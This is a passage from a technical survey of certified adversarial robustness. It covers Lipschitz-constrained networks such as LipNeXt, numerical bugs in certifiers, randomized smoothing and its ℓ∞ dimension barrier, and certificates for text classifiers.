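Even an exact Lipschitz constant would give only a small certificate for an ordinary network. Brau and colleagues show one that classifies a CIFAR-10 photograph with a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The network's Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least 10.2/(0.07·√2) ≈ 103, and no valid certificate for that photograph could exceed about 0.07. Useful certificates need a network with a small, known Lipschitz constant.

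### Building a network with a known constant

Most designs make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so the product of the layers' constants is 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but it can make the margins very small. For example, a layer that keeps the first coordinate and divides the second by ten has a constant of 1. Ten such layers shrink any difference in the second coordinate by a factor of ten billion, and later 1-Lipschitz layers cannot enlarge it.

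Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they preserve the length of every vector, as rotations and reflections do. There are three main ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training:

- A penalty such as ‖WᵀW − I‖² pushes W towards orthogonality, where I is the identity matrix. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so the constant may exceed 1.
- A formula turns any matrix θ into an orthogonal one, and training adjusts θ. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number a, and the exponential is a rotation by the angle a.
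- The optimiser itself moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

Activation functions can lose information too. ReLU, for example, turns both −1 and −3 into 0. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort as an alternative in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018). It divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group, so with groups of two, (2, 5) becomes (5, 2). Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the vector. GroupSort can also reproduce ReLU. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that sorting the pair (x, 0) gives ReLU(x) as the first value.

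Training must also enlarge the margins, because a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins certifies only radii too small to be useful. An image x is certified at ε if its margin M(x) exceeds √2·L·ε, and the hinge loss max(0, √2·L·ε − M(x)) penalises any shortfall. For the input with a margin of 0.5, the loss at ε = 108/255 is about 0.1.

GloRo instead adds an extra class, whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. Suppose L = 1, the top score is 0.5 and the runner-up's is 0. At ε = 72/255, the extra class scores 0.40, which is below the top score, so the image is certified. At ε = 108/255, it scores 0.60 and the network abstains. Ordinary cross-entropy training with this extra class then directly rewards certified predictions. A newer loss, logit annealing, reduces the reward for images whose margins are already large, leaving more of the network's capacity for the others.

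Although rescaling a finished network doesn't change its radii, the choice of L matters during training because cross-entropy depends on the size of the scores. With two classes and L = 1, a margin of 0.5 gives the top class a probability of only 62%, so training continues to widen the margins of images the network already classifies correctly. If L is 32 and the margin is 16, the probability is almost 100% and training mostly corrects the remaining errors. A small L therefore favours robustness over accuracy. In an experiment by Chiron and colleagues, a 1-Lipschitz network was much less accurate than a 32-Lipschitz one. Many methods get the same effect as a large L by keeping L = 1 and dividing the scores by a small constant, called the temperature, inside the loss.

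### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

A score with a limited slope can still give a good robust classifier. For two classes and a single score F with Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is |F(x)|/L. The distance classifier described earlier, which picks the nearest class, has the score (D₂ − D₁)/2, where D₁ and D₂ are the distances from x to the two classes. This score is 1-Lipschitz, so every member of either class has a certified radius of at least half the separation between the classes. The remaining question is whether networks made of constrained layers can represent such functions.

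Even |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is hard to represent with norm-constrained ReLU layers. The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and the last layer adds the two ReLU outputs, so each has a spectral norm of √2. Dividing both layers by √2 to bring their norms down to 1 gives |x|/2, so the certified radii are half as large as they could be. Brau and colleagues recall a proof that no stack of norm-constrained ReLU layers can represent |x| with its full slope. Replacing ReLU with GroupSort solves the problem. The first layer gives (x, −x)/√2, GroupSort turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives exactly |x|.

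Anil and colleagues proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output Lipschitz function. According to Brau and colleagues, this result holds for ℓ∞ but does not immediately extend to ℓ2, the norm used in the certificate above.

For ℓ2, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks with residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. Their layers compute

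x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. Every such layer is 1-Lipschitz. With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. With two inputs and W = (−1, 1)/√2, it turns (2, 5) into (5, 2), so it can sort pairs just as GroupSort does.

Murari and colleagues' proof relies on the ability to take maxima and minima. Anil and colleagues show that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all other 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded region if it meets two conditions. The family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, and for any two points and any pair of values the slope limit allows there, it must contain a function that takes those values at those points. Murari and colleagues first prove their result for networks of unlimited width and depth, and then for networks of fixed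 width with norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers.

These theorems show that suitable networks exist, but not that training will find them. They also mainly concern functions with one output, whereas a classifier with ten classes has ten outputs. Murari and colleagues state an extension to several outputs, but Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unknown.

### Attention has no finite constant

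Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many image classifiers, do not fit this scheme. Their attention layers replace each element of the input, called a token, with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on products of tokens, so when one token is large, a small change in another can change the output greatly.

Take two tokens, a and b, each a single number, and set all the trained weights to 1. The new value of a is

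(a·e^{a·a} + b·e^{a·b}) / (e^{a·a} + e^{a·b}).

At a = 0, the slope of this expression with respect to a is 1/2 + b²/4. The slope grows without bound as b increases (it is 25.5 for b = 10 and 2,500.5 for b = 100), so no finite L works for all inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so the constant is finite for images, but multiplying large constants over many layers gives bounds as useless as those for ordinary networks.

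Researchers have built Lipschitz versions of attention. One uses squared distances between tokens instead of products, but its bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Randomized smoothing, which also amounts to a Lipschitz bound, avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box.

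### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduces the largest 1-Lipschitz networks so far, with up to two billion parameters. Earlier networks of this type mostly had fewer than 100 million parameters and improved little when made larger, partly because keeping their layers orthogonal took so much computation.

Its optimiser keeps each weight matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by a small rotation at every step. Computing the rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, but for small steps the first few terms of its series are enough. For a rotation of 0.03 radians in the plane, the first three terms stretch a vector by about one part in ten million. To stop these errors from accumulating, the method resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

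LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours. A convolution that averages neighbouring pixels, for example, turns the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros, and no later layer can recover it. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and flip its sign.

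Each LipNeXt block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a sixteenth of them in each of four directions, and undoes the mixing. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels. Without the shifts, one version's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The table gives results that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. AOL and BRONet are earlier networks; AOL's layers are nearly orthogonal and BRONet's are orthogonal. The generated data are images from a diffusion model.

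| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
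| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Increasing model size improves ordinary accuracy more than certified accuracy at the larger radii. Without generated data, the bigger LipNeXt had lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at radii 72/255 and 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With generated data, doubling the model from 256 to 512 million parameters added 4.5 points of ordinary accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at 108/255. Adding generated images helped much more, raising BRONet's certified accuracy at that radius by 12 points.

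On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 41.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at ε = 1. The earlier certified accuracy in the comparison was 14.2%, but from a network with only 51 million parameters. A separate LipNeXt trained for the smaller radius of 36/255 reached 57.0% ordinary and 41.2% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy was only half a point higher than that of an 86-million-parameter BRONet trained with generated data.

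Increasing the width still seems to help at ε = 1. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers made almost no difference.

### When the program breaks the proof

The certificate's guarantee holds for exact numbers, and a program can violate its assumptions. The radius has L in the denominator, so a program that underestimates L overstates the radius.

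Power iteration, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, can underestimate it. It starts from a vector v, repeatedly replaces v with WᵀWv, and uses ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ as its estimate. W stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. If the starting v is orthogonal to the direction that W stretches most, the estimate may never reach the norm.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix W with WᵀW, then takes the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries, which is never less than that matrix's spectral norm. Each replacement squares the spectral norm, so the method takes one more square root per replacement. The table shows both methods for a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2.

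| Steps | Power iteration from v = (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

With the first estimate from power iteration, certified radii would be 26% too large. Gram iteration can only make them too small.

Programming errors can do far more damage. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports one in the published code of GloRo. After each step of power iteration, the code rescaled the vector v by dividing it by ‖v‖ + 10⁻⁹, with the 10⁻⁹ added to avoid division by zero. If a layer's weights were very small, ‖v‖ fell far below 10⁻⁹, so v shrank at every step and the estimated Lipschitz constant was much too low.

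To exploit this, they trained an ordinary MNIST classifier and then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's output essentially the same. But the GloRo code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of them supposedly certified, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. Someone could publish such a model online with an apparently valid guarantee.

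The same code certified at every radius any input whose scores were all equal, although such an input lies on the decision boundary. It also failed when weights were near 10⁻³⁸. Their squares were too small to represent and rounded to 0, so the code calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified everything.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and accounts for the error from any digits it drops. For an MNIST network trained with GloRo's method, it gave a certified accuracy of 95.40% at radius 0.3, 0.01 points below the GloRo code's figure. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, it gave 35.95%, 0.22 points below the GloRo code's figure. The flaws in the old code therefore hardly affected the results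 for these honestly built networks, but a user who downloads a model cannot assume that its builder was honest.

Computing the constants in exact arithmetic is slow. It took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, although certifying each output afterwards took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Like most verifiers, it assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

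That assumption is more doubtful for networks that use low-precision arithmetic. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which rounding can change a value by up to about 0.4%. A matrix that is orthogonal in theory may stretch some vectors slightly after rounding. If each of 32 layers had a constant of 1.004, the product of the constants would be about 1.14, and a certifier that assumed 1 would overstate every radius by about 14%. Rounding errors often partly cancel, so the real effect may be much smaller, but Hu and colleagues give no bound on it. Gram iteration could bound the constants of the stored matrices, but a complete guarantee would also have to account for rounding while the network runs.

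## Lower bounds from randomized smoothing

The certificates in the last two sections depend on a network's weights, and are usually useful only for networks built or trained for certification. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works for any size and architecture. It certifies a new classifier, made from the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. But each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong.

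### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any classifier, which the literature calls the base classifier. Let η be Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every input value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often on noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + η) = c ).

Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat" and the rest "dog" or "fox". Then g returns "cat", and the vote share of "cat" is p = 0.9. A slightly altered photograph produces nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, so the vote share of "cat" cannot fall much.

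Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind with tools from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published statistic. Li and colleagues then proved a stronger one, but both gave smaller radii than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g keeps its answer for every change with an ℓ2 length below

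R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.282, the photograph has a certified radius of 0.641 when σ = 0.5. The noise is far larger than this radius, with a typical length of 0.5·√3072 ≈ 27.7 on a CIFAR-10 image.

### From a vote share to a radius

If an adversary shifts x by δ, the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead of x. To certify x, we need to find the lowest share of "cat" votes that any base classifier with share p around x could have around x + δ.

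Suppose first that noisy copies can land in only four regions, with these probabilities:

| Region | Probability from x | Probability from x + δ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 4 |

If "cat" has 70% of the votes at x, the worst case is that f answers "cat" only in regions 1 and 2, and the share at x + δ drops to 30%. If "cat" has 90%, the worst case is regions 1 to 3, and the share drops to 60%, which is still a majority. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) proves that the worst classifier always fills its "cat" region in order of increasing ratio. Statisticians use the lemma to find the best test between two hypotheses, which here are that a noisy copy came from x and that it came from x + δ.

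For Gaussian noise, the ratio at a point z is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length. The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and "cat" on the near side. Along any one direction, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A "cat" share of p therefore puts the boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving x towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ leaves a share of

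Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves "cat" with at least 75% of the votes, and a change of length 0.641 could bring it down to 50%.

This calculation assumes that all the other votes might go to a single rival. The lemma also limits how much a rival's share can grow, as *UniCR* (2022) states it. If the top class has a share of at least p_A and every other class has at most p_B, the radius becomes

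R = (σ/2)( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, this formula gives a certified radius of 0.384, compared with 0.127 from the simpler formula. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) notes that implementations usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces this formula to the simpler one.

### How tight the radius is

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. For any change δ longer than the certified radius, some base classifier has the same shares at x, but its smoothed version gives a different answer at x + δ.

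For a linear classifier, the certificate equals the true radius. Smoothing doesn't change its predictions, because the noise is symmetric. For example, the linear classifier used earlier has a true ℓ2 radius of 2.4 at (3, 2). With σ = 2, the vote share there is Φ(1.2) ≈ 88.5%, and the formula gives 2·Φ⁻¹(0.885) ≈ 2.4.

For other classifiers, the certificate can be far smaller than the true robust radius. The theorem allows f to be random, so suppose f returns "cat" with probability 0.9 whatever the input. The smoothed classifier then returns "cat" everywhere, so its robust radius is infinite, but with σ = 0.5 its certificate is only 0.641.

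The radius formula can also be stated as a Lipschitz bound. The score σΦ⁻¹(p) is 1-Lipschitz in x for every network, even one whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Estimating the vote share

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and select the most frequent class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class. The class won the first sample, so its share there is likely to be too high.
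3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the true share, using a method that overestimates it with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius that the formula gives for the bound. Otherwise, abstain.

The lower bound is the share p at which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is exactly α. If all n votes agree, that probability is pⁿ, so the bound is α^(1/n). For 100,000 unanimous votes, the bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.81. The certified radius from 100,000 votes therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a constant classifier, whose true radius is infinite.

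The table shows the effect of the sample size for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Radius if 90% of votes agree | Radius if all votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

For an image with a 90% share, most of the 100,000 runs add very little to the certified radius. Raising the cap to 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous votes, and raising it to 5σ takes 24 million. A larger σ raises the cap without more runs, but it makes the noisy images harder to classify.

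### What a probabilistic certificate promises

The 0.1% error rate is a probability over the random noise drawn during certification. For any input, each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust. This does not mean that 0.1% of attacks succeed, since no attack within the radius of a correct certificate can change g's answer. If the certificate is wrong, an adversary may have an attack that always works.

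For a test set of 10,000 images, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average. To be 99.9% confident in all of them at once, one can lower α to one in ten million for each image. Brau and colleagues list the added burden of greater confidence among the drawbacks of smoothing, but here, with the same 100,000 votes, the cap falls only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

The certificate applies to g, an ideal vote over unlimited noisy copies, but a real program can only use a limited sample. With probability at least 99.9%, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure either returns g's answer or abstains. An adversary who stays inside the certified radius cannot change g's answer, but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the program usually abstains. To prevent this, one could certify a smaller radius within which the lead stays large. In the example with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, "cat" keeps at least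 75% of the votes for every change up to 0.30.

### Accuracy, cost and denoising

Cohen and colleagues applied smoothing to ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50 network that they trained on noisy images. Within an ℓ2 radius of 1, an adversary can change ten pixels by 80 brightness steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
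| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

They also report 19% at radius 2.0 and list σ = 0.5 for it, presumably by mistake, since 100,000 votes at that noise level cannot certify a radius above 1.91. The certified figures come from only 500 images, so sampling error alone could shift them by about four percentage points. Even so, the result at radius 1 is well above LipNeXt's 22.4%.

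LipNeXt needs one run per image, whereas each smoothing certificate took 110 seconds on ImageNet and 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 on a single graphics card. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by smoothing would take about 64 days. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image and reached 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25, but the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

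The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is large only if f classifies noisy images correctly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply for networks trained only on clean images. Training on noisy images avoids this, but it usually requires a separate network for each noise level and can lower accuracy on clean images.

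Diffusion models make it possible to use existing classifiers for randomized smoothing. They generate images by removing noise step by step, so they can also remove Gaussian noise from a photograph. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) describes a 2023 method by Carlini and colleagues that adds noise to the input, removes it with an off-the-shelf diffusion model and passes the result to an off-the-shelf classifier. The denoiser and classifier together act as the base classifier, so the smoothing proof applies unchanged and neither model needs retraining. Unlike the image-cleaning defences described earlier, this method has a guarantee, which comes from the vote share.

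Delattre and Cao describe the method's certified accuracy on ImageNet as state of the art. The method still needs 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input, and each sample now requires running a diffusion model as well as a classifier.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent certified accuracies for HyCAS, a network that combines limited Lipschitz constants with internal noise. On ImageNet, they are 55.6% at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at radius 1. On CIFAR-10, they are 56.7% and 36.8%.

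There are two reasons to doubt these results. For plain smoothing on ImageNet, Dhar and colleagues list certified accuracies of 48.7% at radius 0.25 and 36.8% at radius 0.5, nearly the same as Cohen and colleagues reported at radii 0.5 and 1.0. The paper seems to list the older results at half their true radii, which makes the baseline look weaker than it is. It also claims that a stack of 2-Lipschitz blocks is itself 2-Lipschitz, but the product rule only bounds the Lipschitz constant of k such blocks by 2ᵏ, so the stated argument does not support the certificate.

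### The dimension barrier for ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ change of size ε can alter all d input values by ε, so its ℓ2 length can reach ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, an ℓ2 radius of 0.641 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0116, or about 2.95/255. On ImageNet, the same ℓ2 radius gives only 0.42/255. Any change to an 8-bit image alters at least one value by 1/255 or more, so this ℓ∞ certificate covers no altered 8-bit image. Reaching the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, at least 99.975% of the votes must then be for the same class.

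Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 because it spreads equally in all directions. Cohen and colleagues suspected that suitable noise existed for other norms, and this is true for ℓ1. Yang, Duan and colleagues used uniform noise to reach 25% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 4, compared with 14% for earlier work with Laplace noise. For text, later methods randomly delete or substitute words. For ℓ∞, however, three theorems from 2020 show that changing the noise does not remove the dependence on dimension.

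*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum et al., 2020) considers noise that would certify radius ε for every base classifier, at every input where the top class leads the runner-up by more than some gap γ. For any shift v that the adversary can make, it must be impossible to reliably tell noisy copies of x from noisy copies of x + v. Otherwise, a base classifier could answer "cat" for the first and "dog" for the second. In one dimension, no interval of length ε can therefore contain more than a fraction γ of the noise's probability, so the noise must spread over a length of at least ε/γ.

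In higher dimensions, an adversary has many long shifts available. In four dimensions, the shifts (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) all have ℓ∞ size 1 but ℓ2 length 2, and they are perpendicular to each other. The noise has to hide a shift of length 2 in each of these four directions. In d dimensions, at least d/2 perpendicular shifts have lengths of about ε√d. Adding up the spread needed in all these directions shows that the variance of the noise on at least 99% of pixels must grow in proportion to d. For ℓp norms with p > 2, it must grow as d^(1−2/p).

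Blum and colleagues conclude that smoothing can do little better than dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d. This is true of the growth with d, but the constants in their theorem are too weak to rule out a much better choice of noise at CIFAR-10's image size. For 8/255 with a gap of 0.8, the theorem requires average noise of only about 9 brightness steps per value, whereas Gaussian noise would need about 346, more than the whole range from black to white.

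*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), by Kumar and colleagues, gives an upper bound on the radius that smoothing can certify. If the noise on each of the d input values is independent and has the same distribution, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2−1/p) for p > 2. For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise.

Yang, Duan and colleagues object that Blum and colleagues' result is only indirect evidence, because large noise does not by itself prove that accuracy must be low. Their own theorem is about accuracy. When d is large, no smoothing method that uses only label probabilities can have nontrivial certified accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d. This holds for any noise, even if its distribution depends on the input.

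Smoothing can still do better than these rates suggest on highly redundant images. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images tolerate more noise. Suppose we enlarge an image from 56 to 224 pixels per side by repeating each pixel. Averaging each block of 16 identical pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so the enlarged image can tolerate four times as much. The certified ℓ2 radius and √d both grow by a factor of four, so the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The barrier therefore matters most when additional pixels add new information.

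### Using more than the vote share

The radius formula assumes the worst base classifier with a given vote share, and additional measurements can rule that classifier out. Among all base classifiers with share p, a linear classifier's share falls fastest as x moves. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, it falls at a rate of 0.35 per unit of distance. If the measured rate is lower, the base classifier cannot be the linear worst case, and the certified radius can grow. Mohapatra and colleagues and Levine and colleagues used this rate to certify classifiers in 2020 (cited in Zhang and Frank, 2026, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*).

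Zhang and Frank apply the idea to models that predict a number, such as the angle of a rotated digit. The smoothed prediction is the average over noisy copies, and the certificate guarantees that it moves by at most a tolerance τ. If only the variance C of the noisy predictions is known, the certified radius is

R = σ√( ln(1 + τ²/C) ).

With σ = 0.5 and C = τ = 1, this is 0.416. If the smoothed prediction also has zero slope at the input, their improved formula gives 0.535. In practice, they estimate only the length of the slope vector, because estimating all its components would take too many samples. These certificates use more information than Yang, Duan and colleagues' theorem allows for, but they concern ℓ2 changes and do not show how to overcome the ℓ∞ barrier.

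Another approach is to smooth in fewer dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) first removes directions in which natural images hardly vary, so changes of any size in those directions have no effect. This can greatly enlarge the volume of the certified region, but it may not help against the worst ℓ∞ change. Photographs often differ in overall brightness, so the projection probably keeps a change that brightens every pixel by ε, which has the full ℓ2 length of ε√d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in a lower-dimensional space and proves a tight ℓ2 radius for the original image.

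### Faster certificates

Some methods use fewer samples without weakening the guarantee. Lin and colleagues cite 2024 work by Voracek that uses optimal confidence intervals, and methods that choose the number of samples for each input. They also cite a method by Bhardwaj and colleagues that trains a model to predict the vote counts. This method is faster but has no formal guarantee, because nothing limits the error of the predicted counts.

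Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, replaces most of the network runs with a calculation. It approximates the network's internal features by a linear function around the input and works out how Gaussian noise would spread the class scores. It then converts the result into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. The votes come from random draws from this distribution, which take much less computation than running the network. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, the method was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

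Lin and colleagues claim that the formal guarantee still holds, but their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution. The radius formula requires a lower bound on the network's true vote share. A linear approximation is accurate for small changes to the input, but noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image. If a network's scores are flat near the input but change sharply a little further out, the approximation doesn't capture the change and can overstate the share.

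When the true share is 90%, ordinary sampling with 100,000 votes usually gives a lower bound within half a percentage point of it. A faster method that certifies a much larger radius for the same network, noise and image has therefore probably overestimated the share, unless the votes are nearly unanimous. Without a proven limit on its approximation error, the faster method's radius is only an estimate, like the CLEVER score.

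## Certificates and limits for text and language models

Raising a pixel value by 1/255 leaves a picture looking the same. Text has no such small steps, because it consists of characters or words from a finite list. An adversary can also make a text longer or shorter, which leaves the difference x′ − x used by every ℓp norm undefined.

### Counting edits

The usual substitute is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The edits can apply to characters, words or tokens (the words and word fragments that language models take as input).

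The sentence "it is not working" has 17 characters, from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. One substitution can produce 442 different texts, one insertion 469 and one deletion 17, for a total of 928 texts one edit away. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) quotes a general lower bound on such counts, which for this sentence gives at least 312,785 texts within two edits and 63.9 million within three.

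One of the 928 texts is "it is now working", where changing "not" to "now" has reversed the meaning. With images, a researcher can shrink ε until no allowed perturbation changes the correct label, but the smallest change to a text is one edit, and that can be enough to change the label. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He hates cat" and "He likes cat", which differ by one word. A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one word at either sentence must give both the same label and so misclassify one. The problem depends on the task, because changing "not" to "now" rarely changes the topic of a news article.

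### Lists of permitted substitutes

One remedy is to decide in advance which words may replace each other. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word up to eight substitutes with similar meanings. They used a language model to exclude substitutes that made the text much less plausible. The adversary may replace every word at once, each with a substitute from that word's list. This allows a median of 10³¹ variants per film review in the IMDB dataset.

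The certificate uses interval bounds. The network converts each word into a vector. The verifier finds the smallest box containing the vectors of a word and its substitutes, then propagates the boxes through the network as it would for an image. Suppose "good" has the vector (0.8, 0.2), "fine" has (0.4, 0.6), and the score is the sum of the two coordinates. Both words score 1, but the box also contains (0.4, 0.2), which scores 0.6 and belongs to neither word. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the word vectors along with the network to make the boxes tighter. Without this step, certified accuracy on IMDB never exceeded 52.2%, about the same as guessing between "positive" and "negative".

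Their best network had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 reviews and an accuracy of 75.0% under an attack that searched for harmful combinations of substitute words. Its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. An ordinarily trained network of the same type had a certified accuracy of 0.1% and an accuracy of 7.9% under the attack. Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

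This certificate covers any number of word substitutions from the lists, but no insertions, deletions or typing errors. The lists also cannot be extended by chaining them together, because chaining groups words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as identical, which would make a model automatically robust. But linking each word to its neighbours, and those to theirs, put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

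Interval bounds also fail on deeper networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they became too loose to use on BERT, an early transformer, because their width grows exponentially with depth.

### Smoothing by deletion

Huang and colleagues' method, RS-Del, covers insertions, deletions and substitutions together. It is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes each element of the input with probability p instead of adding Gaussian noise.

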